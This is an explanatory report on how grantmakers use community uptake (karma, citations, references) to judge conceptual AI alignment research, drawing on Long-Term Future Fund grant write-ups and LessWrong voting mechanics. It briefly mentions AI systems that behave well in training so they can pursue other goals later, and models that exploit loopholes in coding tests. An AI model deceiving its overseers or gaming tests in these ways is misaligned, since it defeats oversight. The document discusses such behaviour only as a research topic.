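# Community Uptake as Evidence of Progress in Conceptual Alignment Research

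## Why is progress in conceptual alignment research hard to see?

AI alignment is the field of research on making AI systems do what people intend. Conceptual alignment research is the part that proceeds mainly by definitions, arguments and theory rather than experiments. Its researchers write essays, proofs and forum posts about how advanced AI systems might go wrong and what might prevent it, and there is usually no test that such writing could pass or fail. Charitable funds pay for much of this work, and they decide whom to fund partly by looking at a piece of research's uptake, meaning whether other people visibly read it, vote for it, link to it, cite it, build on it or use its terms. Uptake is a proxy for progress towards solving the alignment problem, which nobody can measure directly.

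### What conceptual research produces

Typical outputs are:

- a definition, such as a precise account of what it means for an AI system to seek power;
- a threat model, which is an account of how harm could come about, such as a system that behaves well in training so that it can pursue other goals later;
- a framework, such as the 2018 proposal by Geoffrey Irving and colleagues to have two AI systems debate each other while a human judges.

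Nobody can measure whether a definition of power-seeking has improved by counting something before and after it is revised. By contrast, engineers who want a model to exploit loopholes in its coding tests less often can count how often it happens, change the training and count again, though they may still argue about what the new number means.

The term "conceptual alignment research" goes back at least to adamShimi (2021), in *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research*, who contrasted it with applied work that tests the ideas experimentally or adapts existing fields such as deep learning. A single project can include both kinds of work. When a commenter from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest alignment organisations, asked where to put software experiments on ideas far outside current machine learning, adamShimi replied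 that the experiments count as applied and the rest as conceptual. adamShimi also argues that both are needed, because people with only conceptual success would know what to do but have no means of doing it in time, while people with only applied success could build systems without knowing what to be careful of.

### The missing ground-truth signal

A field has a ground-truth signal when some event in the world shows whether the work is succeeding, whatever the researchers think of it. John Wentworth, an alignment theorist, has argued that alignment has no good signal of this kind. Wentworth compared it with cancer research, where much of the work may be useless but some good results get through because clinical trials eventually show which treatments help. Since alignment has nothing like a trial, Wentworth expects that after a large influx of money, people whose projects contribute nothing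 would come to set the standards for success, and those standards would then determine which ideas spread and who gets grants.

Wentworth was arguing against large-scale government funding, and several people in the same discussion rejected that conclusion. One pointed out that machine learning is a huge field that is funded largely by public money and still makes progress, but attributed this partly to good empirical feedback, which Wentworth thinks alignment lacks.

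A funder might respond by paying only for work that has feedback. Wentworth argues that the lack of feedback is no accident, because the dangers people can see coming are the ones that give good feedback, and those need research least. This seems too strong, since people can measure a problem for years without knowing how to fix it. But funding only measurable work still looks risky if even some of the worst failures would first appear in systems that nobody has built yet, because a funder who insists on measurable results will tend to neglect them.

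In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) describe the same difficulty. To improve AI capabilities, people train a model, score it on a benchmark, adjust the training and repeat. The equivalent score for alignment would be whether a deployed model takes a misaligned action, but nobody can safely deploy a dangerous system to find out. Researchers therefore use substitutes, such as honesty tests, experiments on weaker models and readings of a model's internal activity, and then have to judge what the results show about how a model would act once deployed.

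Bowkis and colleagues call that judgement a fuzzy task, meaning one without clear criteria for a good answer, whereas proving a theorem is a crisp task. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to check, such as telling whether a photograph contains a bus, but on others people make systematic errors. Their example is the luminiferous aether, the medium through which light waves supposedly travelled. Physicists widely accepted it in the nineteenth century without supporting evidence, and gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905.

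Physics recovered because later experiments exposed the error. Psychology, where hypotheses are harder to verify, has corrected itself less well. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that alignment can rely on this kind of correction, because the event that exposes a mistake could be the deployment of a dangerous system. They add that researchers might be unable to tell, at any given moment, whether most alignment research is right or wrong.

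All of this applies to alignment experiments too, but progress is even harder to see in conceptual research. An honesty test at least produces a result for people to interpret, whereas an argument that future systems will seek power may lead only to more arguments.

### What people can check, and what they can only argue about

In a 2025 essay on automating alignment work, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorted research by how people can evaluate it. Some areas have a number that everyone wants to raise or lower. Ordinary empirical science has no single number, but scientists can draw predictions from an interpretation and run another experiment. They can also use formal methods, which means checking the mathematics. For other questions, neither experiment nor proof helps much. Carlsmith's examples are philosophy, futurism and certain political debates, where "you think about it, you argue,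 you come to a view", and nobody learns afterwards whether that view was right.

Carlsmith puts much of alignment research in this last group: threat models, overall strategies, attempts to formalise concepts, and proposals that nobody can test yet. As AI systems improved, researchers could test by experiment some ideas that had begun as pure theory, including debate and the worry about systems that behave well only in training. Carlsmith calls work conceptual if it can't be tested this way before people have to decide whether to rely on it.

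That is a slightly narrower category than work that proceeds by definitions, arguments and theory, because it leaves out whatever a proof can settle. In practice the difference is smaller than it looks. A mathematician can verify every line of a theorem about idealised agents, but whether real AI systems resemble those agents is still a matter for argument.

Carlsmith thinks people's record of judging such arguments is fairly weak, given how long philosophers and political thinkers have disagreed, but not worthless. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) provide a little data in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*. They wanted to score AI models on questions that have no practically verifiable answer, so they rated arguments instead of answers. The ratings cover 1,461 arguments against 560 texts that each defend a position, on subjects including decision theory and the risks of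 advanced AI. For about 50 of the arguments, four to six people each gave independent ratings and then spent seven to eight hours in discussion.

The raters agreed with one another more than they agreed with AI models, so careful readers do seem to pick up something in common. Their ratings were still noisy enough that Cooper and colleagues expect a model with the best possible judgement to score about 85 out of 100 on this test. The agreement is also limited evidence, because one researcher, Emery Cooper, rated nearly all of the arguments, and people with similar training can make the same mistake.

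Still, if thinking and arguing are the only ways to judge conceptual work, then uptake is a partial record of other people's judgments, which is the basic reason for a funder to look at it. The record is rough because few readers spend seven hours on a post before voting on it.

### The forums and the funders

Much of this thinking and arguing happens on two connected websites. One is LessWrong, a public forum that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009 for people who want to reason better. Yudkowsky also co-founded MIRI, and many readers who came for the writing on rationality kept reading because of the writing on AI. Anyone can open an account, and users vote posts and comments up or down. Karma is the sum of those votes, with votes from higher-karma users counting for more. In the site's FAQ, the LessWrong team asks voters to treat an upvote as meaning "I want to see more of this".

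The LessWrong team launched the Alignment Forum in 2018 and still runs it, with much stricter entry than LessWrong. According to the AI Alignment Forum's *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, some 50 to 100 members could post there without review in 2021. Working professionally in alignment was not enough to qualify; several existing members had to be excited about a newcomer's research first. The team described the forum's voting as a distributed kind of peer review. The AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome and FAQ* explains that everything on the Alignment Forum also appears on LessWrong, that members can promote LessWrong posts to the Alignment Forum, and that each site has its own karma score.

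Forums matter this much partly because conceptual researchers have had few other places to publish. In 2021, adamShimi knew of almost no conceptual work in the main machine learning conferences and journals. Ryan Carey argued that alignment researchers should publish in those venues, but conceded that papers such as the debate proposal were very hard to publish.

The money comes from a fairly small number of grantmakers. The largest by far is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which mainly spends the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) puts Coefficient Giving's 2025 AI safety grants at $409 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer is Jaan Tallinn, gave about $35 million in the same year. These sums cover all kinds of AI safety work, and only part goes to conceptual research.

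The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) mattered more to individual researchers than its size suggests. It made small grants to people and projects at an early stage, and published its reasons for many of them. EA Funds, which housed it, reports more than 820 grants since 2017, totalling just under $35 million, or a little over $40,000 each on average. The fund's managers closed it in August 2026. The fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* cites the arrival of other funders and the managers' wish to do other work, among other reasons. EA Funds opened a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, at the same time.

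The forums and the funders overlap. Oliver Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind both LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and was one of the LTFF's managers. In July 2026 he launched *Lightcone Commons*, a funding platform on which donors can rank the evaluators they trust and let those evaluators' preferences guide how the money is distributed.

### From notice to progress

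Talk of a post's "impact" can conflate five things. Suppose a researcher publishes a new definition of power-seeking. Other people may notice it, opening the page and perhaps voting. They may discuss it, though a long comment thread can consist mostly of objections. Someone may use it, for instance to prove a theorem or design an experiment. The definition may be correct, meaning that it picks out the right systems and the arguments that rest on it hold. And it may bring researchers closer to solving the alignment problem, by letting people build or check an AI system in a way they could not before.

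Outsiders can observe whether research is noticed, discussed and used, which together make up its uptake. Funders want to pay for correctness and progress, but none of these five properties guarantees the others. A correct theorem can go unread, and a correct definition can be of no help to anyone who builds AI systems. A mistaken proposal sometimes helps a field, because the person who refutes it finds out what a working proposal would need.

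Even a simpler division into sound and unsound work leaves four cases. The examples come from older sciences, where people now know which work was sound.

| | Adopted | Ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | Researchers build on a good idea. Physicists took up special relativity. | A good idea goes to waste, at least for a time. Biologists largely overlooked Gregor Mendel's 1866 paper on heredity until 1900. |
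| Unsound | Researchers build on a mistake. Nineteenth-century physicists accepted the aether. | A bad idea disappears and does little harm. |

A record of uptake shows a funder whether other researchers adopted a piece of work, but the decision about a grant depends on whether the work is good. In physics and biology, experiments eventually led people to drop bad ideas they had adopted and take up good ones they had neglected, though this took decades. Conceptual alignment research has no comparable mechanism that a funder can count on. Its neglected good ideas are also especially hard to study, because such ideas can stay unknown unless someone rediscovers them, as later biologists did with Mendel's laws.

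Five signals make up most of the record that a funder can consult:

- Karma is the weighted vote total on a post or comment.
- In the LessWrong annual review, users nominate, review and vote on posts that are at least a year old.
- Links and follow-on posts come from later authors, who may mention an earlier post or may use, extend, test or criticise it.
- New terms catch on when other people start to use a word or phrase that a researcher coined.
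- Academic citations are references to the work in papers and other scholarly writing.

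## What do grantmakers say they look at?

The LTFF left an unusually full public record of why its grantmakers funded conceptual research. Its managers wrote up many grants under their own names, sometimes at length. The fund has closed, so these write-ups are no longer advice for applicants, but they show how people who knew the field reasoned about what to fund.

### Three grants from 2021

The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) covers 27 grants worth about $1.65 million, including $35,000 for John Wentworth to develop tools for testing the natural abstraction hypothesis. This is roughly the idea that the concepts people use pick out features of the world so natural that a trained AI system would probably arrive at similar concepts.

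Evan Hubinger, a MIRI researcher and temporary manager of the fund, wrote the rationale. Hubinger had read much of Wentworth's work, named one post as an all-time favourite and found the new project very exciting. Hubinger would have supported the grant even without that excitement, reasoning that people who have shown they can do good research deserve "a sort of tenure" to follow their own ideas. Hubinger also reported that Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski were very positive about Wentworth's work. The work was mainly in agent foundations, the theoretical study of what goal-directed agents are, and Hubinger thought MIRI researchers were good judges of that subject.

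In a summary of the grant, the managers added that Wentworth had influenced top AI safety researchers and pushed the field forward. Four of the six managers gave the application the highest possible score. The evidence of influence may overlap with the evidence of approval. The managers did not name the researchers Wentworth had influenced, but Hubinger, Garrabrant and Demski are obvious candidates. If the managers meant them, the uptake behind the grant was largely the good opinion of a few people who worked on similar problems.

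Adam Shimi, who drew the distinction between conceptual and applied research while writing as adamShimi, received $60,000 for a year of independent work. The evaluator, Adam Gleave, particularly liked Shimi's literature review on goal-directedness, which sorted the different reasons researchers have for studying whether a system pursues goals. Gleave thought that universities and corporate labs give people too little reason to write such reviews. Shimi also planned to formalise goal-directedness. Gleave doubted that anyone would find a definition that everybody accepted, but expected the attempts to reveal hidden assumptions, which could make a definition worth funding even if nobody adopted it.

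Gleave's main concern was that Shimi's doctoral research in distributed computing had "only 6 citations", though he noted that the papers had appeared at reasonable conferences, one of them apparently among the best in that field. Gleave said he did not know distributed computing well enough to judge the papers, and relied mainly on Shimi's recent writing about AI. The only citation count in the 2021 rationales therefore concerns work on another subject, which the evaluator could not assess himself, and it did not decide the grant.

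Tegan McCaslin's grant of $80,401 was her third from the fund. She worked on AI forecasting and strategy, which is close to conceptual alignment research and has the same shortage of clear tests. She had written a report comparing the brains of primates and birds, and was drafting another comparing biological evolution with the training of neural networks. Daniel Eth, the evaluator, had read the first report and skimmed the second. He thought she handled fuzzy evidence well, though both projects were weakened by having very few data points.

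Eth also thought that her research had received less attention than it deserved, and that many people who would find it valuable did not know it existed. He attributed this to her being an independent researcher, since independent researchers often lack the organisations and networks through which colleagues share work. He supported the grant and suggested that she post more unfinished work in public. A funder who looked only at reception would have counted the lack of attention against her. Eth could interpret it differently because his opinion of the reports did not depend on how many other people had noticed them.

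### What the later rationales mention

The fund's managers published three more batches of explanations, covering grants made from the second half of 2021 to early 2024. The explanations got shorter as the number of grants grew. In *Long-Term Future Fund*, their report on the second half of 2021, Bergal, Habryka and colleagues attribute this to more grants and limited time. In the last batch, for May 2023 to March 2024, Zhang, Parikh and colleagues explained only seven grants in any detail and gave a line or two on the purpose of each of the others.

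The table shows how often evaluators mentioned each consideration in explanations that do more than state a purpose. The numbers in the last column are approximate because it is not always clear whether a remark about other people's views was a reason for the grant.

| Grants made | Grants explained | Mention karma, annual review results or a citation count | Mention the opinion of a referee, adviser or user |
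|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2021 | about 20 | 0 | about 5 |
| January 2022 to April 2023 | 15 | 0 | about 5 |
| May 2023 to March 2024 | 7 | 0 | about 3 |

No evaluator in any of these batches cites a karma figure, and neither does anyone in the May 2021 report. Influence on other researchers sometimes comes up, but nobody measures it. Evaluators most often mention their own view of the person or the project. Opinions from people they trust come next, in roughly a third of cases.

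The claim that funders consult karma is plausible, but it therefore rests on weaker evidence than their own explanations. LessWrong and the Alignment Forum display a score on every post, so an evaluator who reads an applicant's posts there will normally see the scores and may be swayed by them without mentioning it. Habryka ran both sites while he was evaluating grants. But the rationales don't show that a post's score ever decided whether an applicant got a grant.

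The managers did sometimes cite audience figures. In 2021 Asya Bergal supported a podcast about AI risk partly because each episode had 200 to 400 downloads, although she also called a ranking based on downloads a dubious measure. Zhang and colleagues pointed out that a typical video by Robert Miles, who explains AI safety on YouTube, drew between 100,000 and 200,000 views. A podcast or video is supposed to reach people, so the size of its audience is close to what the funder is paying for, whereas a theorem about agents can succeed with twelve readers if they are the right people. This may be why evaluators quoted such figures for outreach and left them out when they wrote about theory.

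Grantmakers did sometimes notice when work drew no response. When Habryka assessed AI Safety Camp, a programme in which newcomers try out research, he remarked that no alignment researchers seemed to have commented on what the participants of one camp produced. He acknowledged that much of it was in formats that take a long time to engage with, such as code repositories. He worried mostly that the participants might not be getting the feedback they needed on their research directions. He later surveyed former participants, and some reported large benefits, which helped persuade him to fund the camp again.

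These documents probably leave out some unflattering evidence, because the managers showed each write-up to the grantee before publication and grantees could ask to stay out of the reports. Zhang and colleagues warned that their seven highlighted grants were unlikely to be typical. Rejected applications are even harder to study. The Long-Term Future Fund's *The grant decision boundary* describes applications that the managers narrowly accepted or rejected, but fictionalises them to keep the applicants anonymous. The fund's earlier post on what donations would pay for also used fictional examples. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether applicants whose work had been ignored were rejected more often.

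In 2023 the fund asked applicants for evidence of the skills their project needed, which could come from experience, credentials or a remarkable application. It judged projects by their potential to improve the long-term future. Its stated criteria did not include how other researchers had received an applicant's work, but managers often asked about this, usually by talking to people they knew.

### Do funders rely on superficial markers?

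In July 2023, Wentworth's *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* reported that, according to grantmakers, money for alignment had become scarce. One commenter who had talked with funders claimed that they decide mostly on "superficial markers" and generally do not go deep into technical details. The commenter thought that distributing money more evenly, with less selection, would probably not be much worse.

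Wentworth, whose own research the LTFF was funding, took a kinder view. He thought alignment funders had generally understood the problem well enough to see that it mattered before it was a mainstream concern, and so could fund the more useful projects. But judging whether a particular piece of theory helps solve a problem takes more understanding than seeing that the problem matters, so these funders could still rely on markers when choosing between two theorists.

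The rationales contain examples of both. Hubinger, Gleave and Eth had read work by the people they funded and could say what they liked about it. Habryka, by contrast, had engaged little with the core of Vanessa Kosoy's work when he evaluated her. Kosoy studies alignment through the mathematics of learning theory and received $100,000 from the fund in 2023. The work is technically dense, and Habryka had found nobody who could explain it to him fairly simply. He relied on a decent number of positive references and on Kosoy's comments in other discussions, which seemed to him to show a deep understanding of the problem. He said that he was deferring to others and did not put much trust in his own predictions about the work.

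The rationale is candid, and the grant may have been a good one. But it fits the charge, because the value of such references depends on whether the referees had worked through the mathematics themselves, and a reader of the rationale cannot tell whether they had.

Lack of time has the same effect on funders. Ozzie Gooen, another of the fund's temporary managers, estimated in 2021 that a typical $20,000 project might take ten hours to evaluate. By 2023 the fund was receiving about 90 applications a month. At ten hours each, these would have occupied more than five people full time, and most of the managers had other jobs. Many applications need much less time than that, but few could have received the slow reading that a difficult theoretical agenda requires. Open Philanthropy had far more money but, according to people who had spoken to its staff, was also short of qualified evaluators.

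Another commenter under Wentworth's post suspected that funding was hardest to get for people grantmakers did not already know well. Relying on references would predictably have this effect, because an applicant with no contacts in the field has nobody to ask for one.

Zhang and colleagues explain that the LTFF's managers leaned towards funding a project if one of them was very excited about it and the others were roughly neutral. They expected to find more of the rare big successes this way than by looking for projects that everyone mildly liked. Such a fund could support a theorist with one devoted expert reader and almost no public following.

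### Current funders

Several still-active funders have published more about who decides than about what those people should look for. The Survival and Flourishing Fund asks a group of recommenders to estimate how valuable further money would be to each applicant, and its backers use those estimates to allocate grants. Manifund gives individual regrantors a budget to spend largely as they see fit. On Habryka's Lightcone Commons, donors rank the evaluators they trust. All three systems let individuals decide how much weight, if any, to give a much-discussed post, so two regrantors could treat the same record in opposite ways without breaking a rule.

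In 2025 someone who had run an AI policy organisation complained more sharply that five large funders, including Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, were judging most AI governance applications informally, without written criteria. The critic had sent the funders a draft and received some corrections, but none changed this point. Applicants could not find out whether a funder considered citations or press mentions, or how many it expected.

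The complaint concerned governance research and advocacy, but the measurement problem in conceptual work is much the same. The critic wanted funders to borrow scoring rubrics from mainstream philanthropy. Evaluators would award a set number of points for each criterion, and could overrule the total if they explained why in writing. This would at least let applicants and donors see how much weight a funder gives to uptake. It would not make uptake better evidence, and publishing the points for citations or forum votes would give applicants a reason to chase them. For conceptual research, the written explanation seems more valuable than the points, because it lets other people disagree with the argument for a grant.

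### Finding candidates, first grants and renewals

Grantmakers can use uptake at different stages of their work, and the cost of being misled by it changes from one to the next.

Grantmakers looking for candidates need only a reason to start reading someone's work. In 2019 a reader of the LTFF's reports asked why so few of the independent AI safety researchers it funded seemed to have any online presence, and cited Wentworth and Hubinger as examples of people whose writing on LessWrong made them exciting candidates. One of the fund's managers also preferred people who took part in public discussion, but said few of them had applied. Some of the grants had instead come about because another manager did a lot of networking.

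Missing someone good is a more serious mistake at this stage than losing an afternoon to a popular post that turns out to be empty. A funder who never opens McCaslin's reports cannot discover that they deserved more readers. Habryka went further than most and came close to making public writing a condition for one grant. He said that he would probably not have recommended David Manheim, who works on risks from AI and pandemics, without Manheim's record of sharing his thinking openly. That condition requires that other people can examine the work, whether or not they like it.

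Grantmakers often have little evidence of how the community has received an applicant's work when they make a first grant. Hubinger recommended $2,491 for Marc-Everin Carauleanu, who was almost unknown to the managers, to study how altruism evolved in humans. Hubinger liked the idea, thought it showed good research taste, and applied a lower standard because the sum was so small.

For larger first grants, the managers more often looked for someone to vouch for the applicant. In 2019 Alexander Turner applied for $30,000 for research that included impact measures, which quantify how much an AI system disturbs its surroundings. Habryka thought this approach was very unlikely to make much progress on the core problems, and several researchers he spoke to agreed. But others whose judgment he trusted were excited about it, and he wrote that without their endorsement he would probably not have recommended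 the grant, or at least not one of that size.

One researcher's reputation can also help another person get funded. Bergal and colleagues gave Aysajan Eziz $45,000 to work as Wentworth's apprentice. Habryka had little information about Eziz, but he considered Wentworth's research some of the most promising in the field and wanted more people working on it.

When a grant comes up for renewal, the funder can read the work the last one paid for. The evidence for Turner's work built up over his later grants. In 2020 Habryka reported several conversations with people who said that Turner's work had made a difference to their thinking about alignment. In 2021 he had more references and did not look into the application in much more detail. When he recommended $220,000 in 2023, he still disagreed with Turner's choice of direction, but said the work had produced more insight than he expected and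 had shown him to be at least partly wrong about it. An evaluator's change of mind about work he doubted is better evidence than the praise he hears for work he already liked. Habryka also regretted the formal, academic style of Turner's results on power-seeking, because it had led people to read too much into them, which means some of the uptake was based on a misunderstanding.

Wentworth's renewals grew while the public explanations for them shrank. After the $35,000 grant, he received $50,000 in late 2021, with two sentences of reasons, then $180,000 in 2022 and $200,000 in 2024, each with only a statement of purpose. The managers may have had good private reasons, and Hubinger's idea of tenure would justify asking fewer questions of a proven researcher. But asking fewer questions also means that a mistaken early judgment can go unexamined for years.

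When funders consider reception before renewing a grant, they have to work out whose research caused it. The LTFF had supported Logan Smith for two years when he and his collaborators published a method for finding interpretable features inside language models. Anthropic published similar research at around the same time, to great excitement. Zhang considered both groups' work among the most meaningful advances of 2023. A senior researcher who saw a draft objected that only Anthropic's results were strong enough to justify others building on them. Zhang found this plausible but lacked the technical knowledge to settle it.

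Timing is also a difficulty, because many of these grants lasted only six months or a year. Wentworth's $50,000 grant came within nine months of the $35,000 one. The LessWrong annual review has a one-year wait, so it could not yet have covered anything Wentworth wrote with the earlier money.

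## What does a karma score measure?

A karma score is available much sooner than an annual review result. LessWrong displays one as soon as a post appears, and a post collects many of its votes while it is still new.

### From votes to a total

A reader clicks once to cast an ordinary vote, up or down, and holds the button to cast a strong vote. Each vote adds or subtracts a whole number of points, which depends on the voter's own karma, the total for everything that person has written on the site. jimrandomh and other contributors to LessWrong's help pages give these weights:

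| Voter's karma, at least | Ordinary vote | Strong vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 250 | 1 | 4 |
| 500 | 1 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6 |
| 2,500 | 2 | 7 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 8 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 9 |
| 25,000 | 2 | 10 |
| 50,000 | 2 | 11 |
| 75,000 | 2 | 12 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13 |
| 175,000 | 2 | 14 |
| 250,000 | 2 | 15 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 16 |

Vote weights rise slowly with karma. When a user goes from 1,000 karma to 10,000, their strong vote gains three points and their ordinary vote gains none. Still, a strong vote from a user with 25,000 karma counts as much as ordinary votes from ten newcomers.

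Users decide how often to cast strong votes, so two people with the same karma can have quite different amounts of influence. In the comments under *Vote Strength*, one user reviewed six weeks of their votes and reported strong-upvoting between 5% and 25% of posts, but almost no comments. Another had started to strong-upvote more often and thought this was a bad habit.

According to the same discussion, LessWrong strong-upvotes an author's own posts by default, so a post by someone with 25,000 karma starts at 10 points and a newcomer's starts at 1.

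A post with 60 karma may have received ordinary upvotes worth 2 points from thirty users who each have more than 1,000 karma, or strong upvotes worth 10 points from six users who each have at least 25,000. A funder who sees only the total can't tell whether thirty people mildly liked the post or six were enthusiastic about it.

Readers can see the number of votes by hovering over the score, which helps, but the score and count together don't always show whether readers disagreed. If ordinary votes add or subtract 2 points, a post with thirty ordinary upvotes has 60 karma. A post with six strong upvotes worth 10 points each, twelve ordinary upvotes and twelve ordinary downvotes also has 60 karma from 30 votes, even though it divided its readers.

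A voter's weight is also weak evidence of what the voter knows. Karma accumulates with volume, so a thousand comments that earn 10 points each are enough for a strong vote worth 9, whether the comments were about decision theory or dating. Six voters with heavy votes who upvoted a theorem about agents may include popular essayists as well as experts on agents.

### The Alignment Forum's separate score

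Far fewer people can vote on the Alignment Forum than on LessWrong. When an Alignment Forum member votes on a post that appears on both sites, the vote changes both scores, while anyone else's vote changes only the LessWrong score. The Alignment Forum shows only its own score. LessWrong shows both side by side and marks the Alignment Forum's with an omega symbol.

For a piece of alignment theory, the Alignment Forum score is probably the more informative of the two, since most of the people who vote there work in the field. But the forum has few members, and many of them would not read any given post, so a couple of votes could change a score noticeably.

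The two scores are also not fully independent. When a non-member submits a post to the Alignment Forum, it appears on LessWrong immediately while it waits for review. According to *Welcome & FAQ!*, the administrators can use the reaction on LessWrong to help decide whether to accept it. A post that LessWrong readers ignore may therefore be less likely to reach the specialists.

### How a score buys attention

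Karma affects who sees a post next. LessWrong's list of latest posts sorts them by karma and age, with a formula that the team took from Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers. *How Hacker News ranking really works* (2013) gives that site's version, before penalties, as:

(points − 1)^0.8 ÷ (age in hours + 2)^1.8

The numerator grows more slowly than the points, and the denominator grows faster than the age. On Hacker News, a four-hour-old story with 4 points would rank above a day-old story with 61. LessWrong has fewer new posts to display, so its constants may make posts lose rank more slowly, but the formula works the same way. Votes keep a post visible for longer, but their effect fades as the post ages, so early votes matter more than late ones.

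Several other things also decide how many people have a chance to vote:

- LessWrong's moderators sort posts into frontpage posts and personal blogposts, and the default list leaves out the personal ones. One frequent author estimated that a slow or mistaken decision could cost a post about half its karma.
- The site's default settings boost posts about rationality and about understanding the world. The team introduced this when writing about AI threatened to crowd out everything else, so an alignment post may need more karma than a post on reasoning to hold the same position.
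- Moderators choose about three posts a week to feature as "curated" and email them to subscribers. In January 2025 LessWrong had more than 30,000 people on that list, and typically over half of them opened the email.

In 2024 the team also changed what logged-in users see by default. *Enriched tab is now the default LW Frontpage experience for logged-in users* describes a page where half the posts come from the old formula and half from a recommendation engine that uses each reader's history, so two readers may now see quite different lists. Part of any score therefore reflects decisions by moderators and software about who sees the post, and readers can't see those decisions in the score.

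### What voters mean by a vote

LessWrong advises users to upvote what they want to see more of, which allows many reasons for an upvote. A reader may upvote an essay because they enjoyed it, because its conclusion seems right, because they think others should see it, or because they are relieved that somebody finally said it in public. Comments have had a separate button for agreement since 2022, but the FAQ describes no such button for posts, so a post's karma combines agreement and appreciation.

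Some voters don't follow the advice. In one discussion of voting habits, a user explained that they usually look at the current score first and don't upvote a comment that already has roughly the score it deserves. For example, they don't upvote a clever joke that already has a few upvotes. They also thought that a post making some good points with bad arguments deserves some encouragement, but worried that a score above 100 would give the arguments too much prominence.

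If everyone voted like this, a post's score would settle near the level readers thought it deserved, however many readers there were. The score would instead keep rising with the size of the audience if everyone upvoted whatever they liked. Real scores reflect both habits in unknown proportions. Someone in the same discussion pointed out that any rule that combines several opinions into one number loses information.

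A funder can safely conclude from a high score that many people, or a few with heavily weighted votes, wanted the post to get more attention, but not that they had checked the argument. For example, a reader might upvote a proof in the hope that someone else will find the mistake in it.

### Why easy subjects score higher

The EA Forum is the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible. It took its system of weighted votes from LessWrong. Two members of the forum's team gave the clearest account of how audience size affects karma, arguing that karma overrates posts on subjects everybody can have an opinion about.

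Most people who vote on a post vote it up, so its karma depends heavily on how many readers feel able to vote. Readers who specialise in global health, animal welfare or forecasting each follow their own subject, but nearly all of them have views on the effective altruism community itself. The team imagined an author who writes about a problem with randomised trials and gets a little appreciation and a few questions, then quickly writes a post about the forum's font and gets comments from everyone.

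A post's karma could depend heavily on how many readers feel able to judge it. Suppose 500 people open each of two posts, and everyone who feels able to judge a post gives it an upvote worth 2 points. An essay on community norms that one reader in five feels able to judge gets 200 karma, while a technical argument that only one in fifty can follow gets 20, even though everyone who understood it approved.

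The EA Forum's figures fit this account. All ten of its highest-scoring posts of 2022 were about the community, although community posts received less than a third of the year's karma. The collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that was a major source of money for the movement, also played a part by giving people a great deal to discuss late that year. The Forum team later gave community posts their own section, as *Design changes and the Community section* explains.

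LessWrong users have described something similar in writing about alignment. One of them satirised the pattern with a list of imaginary posts about hunting a target, in which an allegory about targets and arrows earns 500 points and a report from someone who has killed the target earns 40 and a polite thank-you. Another user said this happens because many more people want to read about alignment than work on it. All of them can follow an essay like *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, Yudkowsky's catalogue of reasons to expect disaster, but a post on a particular training method mainly interests people who already think about that kind of training.

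Another commenter objected that the satire suffered from survivorship bias. Plenty of vague essays about the target get almost no votes and are forgotten, whereas decent concrete work tends to reach about 50 points even when no one comments. The objection seems right, and it leaves a more modest claim, that an accessible subject raises the highest score a post can reach but doesn't guarantee a high score.

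Karma can also be useful as a measure of popularity. An EA Forum reader argued that a high score is useful because it points to something both interesting and accessible. In this reader's view, karma produces few false positives but many false negatives, since good posts can be too technical for most people or go unseen. Those omissions matter little to someone choosing what to read over lunch, but a funder using karma to find neglected theorists would miss the people they were looking for.

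### A hard case: infra-Bayesianism

Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of learning and decision-making by Vanessa Kosoy, whose LTFF grant rested partly on references, and Alexander Appel, who posts as Diffractor. An ordinary Bayesian reasoner assigns probabilities to a set of hypotheses and adjusts them as evidence arrives. The usual guarantees that this works assume that one of the hypotheses is true, but the real world is too complicated for any agent to have a complete description of it in advance. Infra-Bayesianism lets the agent use hypotheses that describe only part of the world. Each hypothesis corresponds to a set of probability distributions, and the agent chooses the action with the best expected result under the worst distribution in the set.

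Following the details takes some topology and measure theory, so few readers can check them. If people voted only on what they could judge, these posts should have very low scores. *Infra-Bayesianism*, LessWrong's index page for the subject, lists the following:

| Post | Date | Karma | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction to the sequence | August 2020 | 111 | 62 |
| Podcast interview with Kosoy | March 2021 | 35 | 12 |
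| Infra-Bayesian physicalism, a 42-minute read | November 2021 | 115 | 24 |
| Proposal to test the theory's definition of an agent | August 2022 | 21 | 4 |

The two main posts did rather well. Both have more karma than LessWrong's FAQ (96) but far less than its welcome page (549). The proposal did poorly, as expected for a post that makes sense mainly to people who already understand the earlier theory. But the interview, presumably the easiest of the four to follow, scored less than a third as much as the 42-minute paper. Audience size can't fully explain these scores, although some people may have listened to the interview elsewhere and never voted.

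Readers' comments suggest another part of the answer. One reader enjoyed and upvoted dense posts of this kind but felt unqualified to comment, and thought the resulting silence made it harder for others to start commenting. Another gave up after four posts of the sequence. A third had given up on several explanations of the theory but still suspected that it contained something worth understanding.

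At least some of the karma, then, probably came from people who respected the work but couldn't check it. Their votes raise the scores and make them less informative. A total of 115 shows that infra-Bayesianism was not ignored, but it would have been little help to Habryka, who needed someone to tell him whether the mathematics was any good.

A post can also keep its score after its author's opinion of it changes. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, which still has 111 points, Diffractor and Vanessa now advise newcomers to start with a later exposition by Brittany Gelb, because their own uses obsolete notation and was not written with teaching in mind.

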